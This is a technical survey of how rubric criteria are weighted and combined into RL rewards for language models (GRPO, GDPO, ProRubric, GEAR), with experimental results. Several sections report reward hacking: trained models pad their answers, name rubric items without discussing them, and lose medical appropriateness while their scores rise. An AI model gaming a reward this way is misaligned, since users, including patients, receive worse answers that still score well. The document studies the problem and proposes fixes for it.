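Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent for answers that state the dose of a medicine and 1 percent for answers that don't. The scores are about +4.6 and −4.6, a gap of 9.2. When asked whether an answer is clearly written, the same judge gives "yes" 90 percent for clear answers and 10 percent for unclear ones, so the scores differ by only 4.4. The judge is correct on both criteria, but stating the dose counts about twice as much as writing clearly.

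Fan and colleagues call this gap the reward gain, and derive its effect by splitting each score into three parts:

score = baseline + gain × satisfied + residual

Here "satisfied" is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is the average score of answers that don't meet it, and the residual is whatever remains, which averages zero. If a fraction θ of answers meet the criterion, it contributes this much to the average reward:

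written weight × (baseline + gain × θ)

The baseline is the same however many answers meet the criterion, so the value of meeting it more often depends only on the other term:

effective weight = written weight × reward gain

The team measured these gains on PointRubric, a dataset that records whether each answer really meets each criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

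Pass-or-fail verdicts remove differences in confidence, but gains can still differ because judges make more mistakes on some criteria than on others. For these verdicts, the gain is the pass rate among answers that meet the criterion minus the pass rate among those that don't. For example, a judge that passes 80 percent of the answers that meet a criterion and 40 percent of the others has a gain of 0.4. Zhu's error rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply a gain of about 0.9.

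Fan and colleagues tried equalizing the gains as a remedy, but this made the total reward less accurate at ranking answers. They tested it under favorable conditions, using the true labels to subtract each criterion's baseline and divide by its gain. They then measured the share of prompts for which the total reward ranked all the answers correctly, meaning by the number of criteria each really met. That share fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent on PointRubric. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89 to 79.14 percent on PointRubric and from 36.99 to 21.95 percent on a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

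This happens because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 2, and scores on both are typically off by 2. After equalizing, the typical error is 0.1 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, so a typical error on the second changes the reward as much as meeting a criterion does. Criteria the judge can check easily often have large gains, so the original imbalance usefully gave noisy criteria less influence. Fan and colleagues also estimated each gain from only the six answers that RubricHub-6 has for each prompt, so some gains were probably small by chance. Equalizing with gains estimated from more answers might do less damage.

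The imbalance helps when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria, but it still causes mistakes when the worse answer meets them. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's original scores ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly in the first case and 86.4 percent in the second.

Fan and colleagues therefore limited extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. For each prompt, their method divides all the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of fully correct rankings to 77.2 percent on PointRubric with Mistral-7B and to 42.1 percent on RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B. The benefit was larger in training. When they trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO, its WritingBench score, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores and to 52.2 with the limited scores.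 Both versions used the same judge and written weights.

### Criteria that most answers already meet

The share of answers that pass a criterion also affects its influence. If a fraction p of answers pass, the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail score is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when half the answers pass and 0.10 when 99 percent do.

In the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, an essential item has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one a weight of 0.3. If 99 percent of answers pass the essential item and half pass the optional one, weight times the standard deviation of the scores is 0.10 for the essential item and 0.15 for the optional one. The optional item therefore has more influence on training overall. Failing the essential item still loses an answer more than three times as many points as failing the optional one, but few answers fail the essential item.

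A criterion has no influence on a group's advantages under a weighted sum when every answer in the group gets the same verdict on it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), every answer in a group got the same verdict on 52 to 81 percent of criteria, depending on the dataset and model.

Low influence is reasonable for a criterion the model has mastered, since little is left to learn. It is a bigger problem for a hard criterion that every sampled answer fails, because the model then learns nothing about that criterion from the group, and the reward depends entirely on the easier criteria.

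### Normalizing each criterion first

Liu and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, designed GDPO to keep information that GRPO loses when it normalizes a sum. The method has three steps:

1. Apply the GRPO formula to each criterion separately.
2. Multiply the results by the written weights and add them.
3. Subtract the mean of these totals over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

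With two pass-or-fail criteria and two answers per prompt, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (computing standard deviations with n − 1). Before its third step, GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 when the totals are 0 and 1, but −1.41 and +1.41 when they are 0 and 2.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish these two cases. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, in which a model learns to call external software in a required format. None of the trained model's test answers followed the format.

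The researchers compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The tool-calling models had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one five times with each method. The mathematics models had up to 7 billion parameters and got separate rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word pieces). The programming model got rewards for passing tests and for length in one experiment, and another experiment added a third reward for code that runs without errors.

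| Task and model | Result | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct calls | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct answers | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Answers over the limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
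| | Answers over the limit | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Code with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The advantage is usually small. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. Fewer of its answers exceeded the limit in all fifteen. Both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model got 55.4 percent of AIME problems right, and 86 percent of its answers exceeded the limit.

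*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO gives an answer the same advantage whenever its scores have the same weighted sum, as long as the other answers' scores in the group don't change. This is a problem only if the weighted sum doesn't fully express what the developer wants. Otherwise, two answers to the same prompt with equal sums are equally good and should have equal advantages.

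GDPO can depart from the written sum because dividing each criterion's scores by their spread reweights the criteria. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 for safety and 0.50 for completeness, and another scores 0.88 and 0.90. With equal weights, the second answer has the higher total, 1.78 to 1.40. But if these two answers are the whole group, GDPO gives an advantage of 0.71 on each criterion to whichever answer scores higher on it, so the answers tie. A safety difference of 0.02, which may be noise, has canceled out a completeness difference of 0.40. Larger groups usually make the distortion less extreme, but GDPO still magnifies differences on any criterion whose scores are close together.

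GDPO is therefore best suited to rewards with arbitrary units, such as the two translation scores. If raters used one carefully defined scale for every criterion, a small spread on one criterion may mean that the answers hardly differ on it, and a developer may want to keep that spread small.

Even after normalizing, a criterion that separates answers on most prompts has more influence over a batch than one that rarely does. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that a criterion's standardized scores have a mean square of 1 in any group of answers whose scores differ and 0 in any group whose scores are all the same. The paper's method multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how far the model has mastered the criterion. GDPO is the special case in which every factor is 1.

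GDPO still adds scores, so strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. *RVPO* (2026) describes GDPO as taking a mean of standardized rewards, and replaces the mean with a soft minimum. Adding scores can also erase differences between answers. Suppose two answers pass only the first of two criteria and a third passes only the second. Each answer's standardized scores on the two criteria are then exact opposites, so with equal weights every total is zero, as in GRPO. This is a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that GDPO can distinguish three answers that each pass exactly one of two criteria.

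### When an easy reward dominates

A model can often raise its reward fastest by improving on the easiest criterion. In the mathematics experiments, writing shorter answers was easier than solving more problems. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward fell at first.

Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

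Under GRPO, lowering a criterion's weight can have no effect on some prompts. If every sampled answer is wrong, the answers differ only in their length rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. A short wrong answer is then favored over a long one just as strongly whether length has a weight of 1 or 0.25. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing each criterion, so a lower weight reduces the push toward short answers on such a prompt, but the correctness reward still doesn't counter it.

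The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested is a conditioned reward, which pays for the easy criterion only when the answer meets the hard one. A short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With a length weight of 1, the total rewards change as follows:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
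| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

The model can no longer earn any reward by giving up on a problem quickly. With GDPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the 55.4 percent before training. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the original 86 percent. With GRPO, accuracy rose only to 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of answers exceeded the limit. Conditioning also made the effect of the length weight more predictable, with lower weights steadily producing more long answers.

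Conditioning requires the developer to decide which criterion comes first, and it withholds feedback on the second until the model meets the first. A model that almost never solves a problem therefore has little chance to learn to answer it briefly. The approach works best when the second criterion has little value without the first. For example, a short answer to a mathematics problem is of little use if it is wrong.

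### Who sets the weights

The designers of a benchmark or rubric often write the weights themselves. PointRubric, for example, has official weights of 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. Fan and colleagues compared these with equal weights, using two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. The official weights did better in only four of the ten cases, worse in four and the same in two, even though they also defined the correct ranking, which should have favored them. Because the judge's gains alter every written weight, weights that are right for true verdicts may not suit a judge's scores.

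The team also trained a small network to choose weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. These learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten cases, mostly by less than 2.5 percentage points. But the network needs labeled examples and can fit them too closely.

Equal weighting has a well-known defense in psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. The predictors were a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. A formula with weights fitted to past students had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings, while equal weights on standardized predictors had a correlation of 0.48. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was 0.19, though that figure covers just 23 students.

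Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights because they fit chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they beat equal weights on new cases. This is a strong argument for equal weights in rubrics whose criteria change with every prompt, because a developer has few scored answers to estimate each weight from. Dawes also argues that people are much better at choosing what to look for than at combining the information. On this view, experts should write the criteria and a simple formula should add up the scores.

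His argument doesn't support simply adding raw scores, because he standardized the predictors first. He was also predicting an outcome from measures that were each positively related to it, a setting in which the exact weights often matter little. When criteria conflict, the weights can matter a great deal, as when increasing the weight on safety by about a sixth moved A ahead of C.

The learned network that weights ArmoRM's 19 criteria for each prompt is called a gate. Its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Wang and colleagues found that most of the criteria were strongly correlated with verbosity, so any such weighting would reward long answers. They corrected each score before applying the gate:

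corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each criterion so that its corrected scores had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Without this step, length would have had a large effective weight even if the gate had given the verbosity criterion a weight of zero.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the test set of answer pairs, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary preference-trained reward model it was built on. The difference doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also had additional training data, separate ratings and the verbosity correction. A comparison with fixed weights on the same 19 scores would have isolated the gate's effect.

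Yazdani and colleagues take an approach from exam scoring. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats each rubric item as a test question and estimates the overall quality of an answer from its pattern of passes and failures. The chance that an answer of quality z passes an item is:

Φ(a × (z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the item, and training updates the network as new verdicts come in. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, with a mild pull toward zero.

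Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. The model also gives more weight to surprising verdicts, such as a strong answer failing an easy item. If items discriminate equally, the ideal weight on an item two units easier or harder than the answer's quality is about 1.5 times the weight on an item whose difficulty equals that quality. If the items differ, no fixed set of weights can be ideal for answers of every quality.

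With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with ordinary rubric points. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method improves answers is modest. Its clearer benefit is that it needs less judging. With only the most informative half of the items judged, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all items judged.

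The main difficulty is the assumption that every item measures one shared quality. This may suit a list of facts that a good science answer should contain, but not C, which is accurate and complete because it includes the instructions that make it unsafe. A single quality score would treat C's low safety partly as a fluke. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several qualities could handle explicit tradeoffs.

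Finally, developers can leave the weighting to raters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators who had rated two answers on the five HelpSteer attributes also said which answer they preferred and by how much, and they could not declare a tie. They had a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, so their choices contained information that the ratings had missed.

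The team first compared two reward models trained only on ratings. The one that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the one that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4. The difference is small, but the simpler model needed no weighted sum. Training the helpfulness model further on the preferences raised its score to 93.7. Overall judgments can thus produce a reward model at least as accurate as one that combines separate scores, though this test itself consists of choosing the better of two answers.

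Training on preferences makes the numbers harder to interpret. A predicted helpfulness rating of 4 means "perfectly helpful", but rewards from the final preference-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test answers. Wang and colleagues warn that these rewards are meaningful only in comparison with those for other answers to the same prompt. The weights are also hidden, and the developer might reject them if they were visible. For example, Hosking and colleagues found that raters penalized refusals much more than factual errors.

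As a compromise, Dawes's review suggests fitting a formula to the raters' overall judgments and using the formula in their place. In one study he cites, psychology students predicted other students' grades from ten measures. A weighted sum fitted to each psychology student's predictions was more accurate than the predictions themselves, probably because the formula keeps the student's usual weighting and drops the inconsistency from case to case. ArmoRM's gate does something similar for preferences between answers. A formula fitted this way also reproduces any mistake the raters make consistently, but the developer can see and change the weights.

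## Whether strength on one criterion may offset failure on another

In a weighted sum, extra points on one criterion can nearly always make up for a point lost on another, and the weights determine how many it takes. Answer C contains dangerous instructions but still has the highest average, because its perfect scores for accuracy and completeness offset its 0.3 for safety. Researchers call this compensation, and they call a rule that allows it compensatory.

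Letting strength on one criterion offset failure on another makes sense when the criteria are partial substitutes, as when a clear example makes up for a clumsy sentence. It makes less sense when failing one criterion removes the value of the others. For example, excellent advice on storing a medicine is of little use to a patient who gets the wrong dose.

### Why a weighted sum favors cheap criteria

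Suppose a medical rubric has 20 equally weighted items, including one for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one for reminding them to drink water. Under a weighted sum, which Fan and colleagues describe as the default for rubrics, making either item 10 percentage points more likely to pass raises the average reward by the same 0.005. The reminder is easy to add, whereas recognizing an emergency takes medical reasoning that the model may lack. The model also never sees the rubric, so an easy way to earn points is to mention everything that might be on it.

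*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. Those two smaller effects are hardly distinguishable from noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more item, and still receive a higher reward.

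### Higher scores and worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on medical prompts whose rubrics had about 30 items each. They tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using two scores. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practicing physicians agreed on and that the team kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

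Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

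The scores come from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with each other. Appropriateness also fell when two other judges scored the answers, though the size of the drop varied. It was only 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. The team also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94 percent of the time.

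To find out whether the combining rule was responsible, the researchers kept the criteria and changed how the judge applied them. In one version they sorted each rubric into two to five groups, and a group earned its points only if all its criteria held:

reward = total weight of the groups in which every criterion holds / total weight of all groups

In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The paper's own method, ProRubric, also groups the criteria, but a language model first rewrites each group as a short description ending with a condition for failure. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer fails the group on recognizing emergencies if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it says.

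| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for change | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
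| ProRubric, moderate penalty for change | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| ProRubric, strong penalty for change | 53.6 | 28.4 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the holistic score a little more. Neither cost any coverage.

The other changes to the weighted sum helped much less or worked only by limiting training. Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control alone doesn't rule out length as the cause of low appropriateness. The model trained on the holistic score is better evidence against that explanation, because its answers were nearly as long as those from the weighted sum but scored 10.7 points higher.

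The team revised the weights by tripling those of critical criteria, setting those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalizing needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at about 25. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric kept nearly half of the coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness, while a weighted sum left appropriateness at 27.9.

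No model trained by reinforcement learning matched the untrained model's appropriateness score, though ProRubric with the strong penalty came within a point. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so a model can gain by adding material. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. The untrained model scored high because its cautious, short answers avoided many mistakes, though they left out most of what the rubrics required.

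Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored higher than any of these methods on appropriateness, at 66.3, and matched ProRubric on coverage. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six samples, so mild selection with a rubric does not necessarily cause the collapse. Part of the advantage may come from the model that wrote the examples, and the fine-tuned model lost more than 5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

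### What the combining rule explains

The experiment doesn't show that an all-or-nothing rule is necessary. Giving each ProRubric group partial credit on a four-level scale produced an appropriateness score of 36.3, almost the same as giving each group either full or no credit. The holistic score also has no explicit rule that every criterion must hold. In all the better versions, the judge never scores each criterion alone.

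The researchers changed the judge's task along with the formula, which also complicates the explanation. They asked the judge whether everything in a group held, rather than computing the group scores from the original verdicts. A judge that reads many criteria together may notice problems that no single criterion mentions. Multiplying the original pass-or-fail verdicts within each group would have isolated the formula's effect.

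The results also depend on the subject. To compare results across four subjects, the team scored answers on general criteria, such as whether they addressed the main request first and left out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
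| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, ProRubric improved on the weighted sum by 7.5 points, but grouping the original criteria or using a holistic score recovered at most 3.2 of those points. Science rubrics tend to require derivations, which a model can't supply just by naming them. In 195 of 300 tests, naming an item didn't change the reward. The model could still earn points by adding correct but unrequested material, and its answers became less focused. Judges disagreed about whether this made the answers worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model's science answers, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

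The researchers don't know why writing improved under a weighted sum. They suggest that the model may integrate added material into a text instead of appending it. A user may also want strength on one criterion to offset failure on another. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric with both model sizes.

### Criteria missing from the rubric

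Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal a few months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, using a weighted sum as the reward, then had three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. In the medical experiment with the more accurate training judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they did not.

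On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent on items that rewarded presence and fell slightly on items that checked for truth or absence.

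The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model in each setting. They also used a weighted sum throughout, so their results fit either explanation.

If no criterion covers needless tests, a model can add one without penalty, because no formula can penalize a problem that none of the scores reflect. A model can also neglect a decision that the rubric does mention if high scores on other criteria compensate for the low one. Compensation is also the more natural explanation for the improvement from grouping, since the criteria stayed the same.

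We can compare the two explanations using another test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which added a criterion to every rubric for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. The added criterion also raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the holistic score.

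Changing the combining rule recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost, adding the criterion recovered 8, and doing both recovered 17 or 18, so the two remedies help almost independently. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the test is unusually favorable to the missing-criteria explanation.

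Some of the benefit credited to the combining rule may also come from the judge filling gaps in the rubric. Adding a needless test lowered the holistic score by 4.5 points even though no criterion forbade it, so the judge evidently applied standards beyond those in the rubric.

### How other rules treat the same answers

The table applies seven rules to the accuracy, completeness and safety scores of answers A, B and C.

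| Combining rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 | C |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | A |
| 1 if every score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Average if safety is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0 | A |

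The median does not depend on how low C's safety score is. The geometric mean is the k-th root of the product of k scores, so a score near zero pulls the reward toward zero whatever the others are. Multiplying one criterion's scores by 10 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the geometric mean needs positive scores with a meaningful zero. Reward models trained on comparisons often produce negative numbers, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

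The minimum allows no compensation at all:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

Using the lowest score as the reward ignores improvements on every other criterion and is sensitive to noise. Suppose an answer is equally good on every criterion and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest score will be on average 0.85σ below the true value with three criteria, and 1.54σ below it with ten. The reward then depends heavily on which criterion the judge happened to underrate.

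A soft minimum gives low scores more weight without ignoring the rest. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) defines it as a weighted average in which score rᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ / T). It behaves like the minimum when T is small and like the ordinary average when T is large. When T is small, raising a high score can lower the reward. With T = 0.1, for example, raising A's accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers its reward from 0.407 to 0.405, because the higher accuracy score gets less weight. The formula −T × log Σ exp(−rᵢ / T) avoids this because it rises whenever any score rises.

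### Groups, gates and vetoes

With pass-or-fail verdicts, the all-must-hold rule is the minimum applied within a group. It changes which improvements pay. If criteria pass independently, making criterion i more likely to pass raises the average reward at this rate:

group's share of the total weight × chance that all other criteria in the group pass

Suppose a group contains three easy criteria that each pass 90 percent of the time and a hard one that passes 20 percent of the time. Improving the hard criterion raises the reward 4.5 times as much as improving an easy one by the same amount. Under an equally weighted sum, both improvements would raise the reward equally.

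The drawback is that a near miss earns no more than a complete failure. With every criterion in one ProRubric group, all the answers got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets, and GRPO learns nothing from such a set. A group that already fails also can't lose more points, which may be why deleting the key advice lowered the grouped reward by only 0.8 points, about as little as it lowered the weighted sum.

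Judging errors also accumulate. If a judge is right about each criterion 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, a perfect answer passes all five criteria in a group 77 percent of the time, and all 20 in a larger group only 36 percent of the time. Asking the judge for one verdict on the whole group may help, but judges often accept an answer that meets only part of a requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited an answer and all three stronger models disagreed. In 32.9 percent of them, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one.

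A gate applies the strict rule only to the criteria that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional. An answer gets a reward of 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. A vision-language model trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than one trained only on checks of the final answer. The two training methods also differed in their criteria and judging, so the gain doesn't measure what the gate contributed. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, uses a weaker version. An answer that breaks a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score for one group of criteria, but the rule then adds the groups' scores together, so other groups can still offset the penalty.

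Developers can also keep a safety failure out of the sum. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. If a conversation contained a serious safety violation, they replaced its advantage with a fixed negative number, −λ, regardless of how good the care was. The other advantages in their method can fall to −5, so a violation is certain to rank last only if λ is greater than 5.

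Adding this veto alone to GDPO, the method that normalizes each criterion separately, reduced violations from 7.6 to 2.8 percent of conversations and lowered average care quality from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Song and colleagues added the veto to a version with better feedback on individual turns, violations fell from 6.8 to 2.1 percent and care quality stayed at 0.82. A strict safety rule therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at its main task. But the rule depends on how accurately the judge detects violations, and a false alarm cancels the reward for everything the model did well in that conversation.

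### Prerequisites

Some criteria should earn credit only if another criterion is met. The length reward that counted only for correct mathematics answers was a simple case with two criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole rubrics with a method called GEAR. A language model first links each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. These links stay the same for every answer to the prompt.

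If a criterion has one prerequisite, GEAR adjusts its score like this:

adjusted score = own score × (prerequisite's score + (1 − prerequisite's score) × λ)

A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The constant λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the dependent criterion wouldn't apply without it. Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.1 for stating the correct dose and 0.9 for explaining when to take it. If the correct dose is a strong prerequisite, the second score falls to 0.25.

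Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medicine, writing and law.

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same links, with no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict version did worse than the plain sum, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes credit that the answer deserved. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of all-must-hold groups, because it was measured with rubric scores, which are closer to coverage than to appropriateness. The strict version also applied its rule to separate noisy verdicts instead of asking the judge about a group as a whole.

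The links have to be meaningful. On the medical test, random links lowered the score from 56.7 to 55.8. A developer can get part of the benefit without a new formula. Writing the same prerequisites into the text of the criteria and using an ordinary weighted sum achieved a little over half of GEAR's average improvement.

People also preferred GEAR's answers, which matters because rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, they chose GEAR's answer over the weighted sum's in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

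GEAR can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and unlinked criteria can still compensate for each other. Wrong links can also remove deserved credit. Two annotators checked 180 links and found 92 percent valid, but their check didn't measure how many links were missing.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

A sum can also limit compensation if each additional improvement on a criterion counts for less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a rule for reward models trained on comparisons. They call an answer good on a criterion if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. With σ the logistic function, the chance of this is σ(reward − reference reward). The combined reward is:

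R = log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + … + log σ(rₖ − referenceₖ)

Adding the logs of the chances is the same as multiplying the chances. So if raters judge the criteria independently for a given answer, R is the log of the chance that the answer is good on all of them.

In an example from the paper, one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two criteria, while another has a 45 percent chance on the first and a 99 percent chance on the second. Their untransformed rewards have the same sum, but the chance of being good on both criteria is 81 percent for the first answer and 45 percent for the second, so the transformed reward clearly favors the balanced answer.

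The slope of the log-sigmoid curve determines how much a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. At a 90 percent chance of being good, a small increase in the original reward adds only a tenth of that increase to the transformed reward, compared with nine-tenths at a 10 percent chance. Further gains on a strong criterion therefore do little to offset a weak one. But if an answer is far below the reference on two criteria, both slopes are close to 1, and a gain on one offsets a loss on the other almost as it would in an ordinary sum.

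Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and harmless, and compared their rule with the best of nine weightings of the original rewards. With their rule, more answers beat the starting model's median on both criteria, whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of several samples. This test requires success on both criteria, which is what the rule aims for, so the result is less informative about users who would accept some tradeoff.

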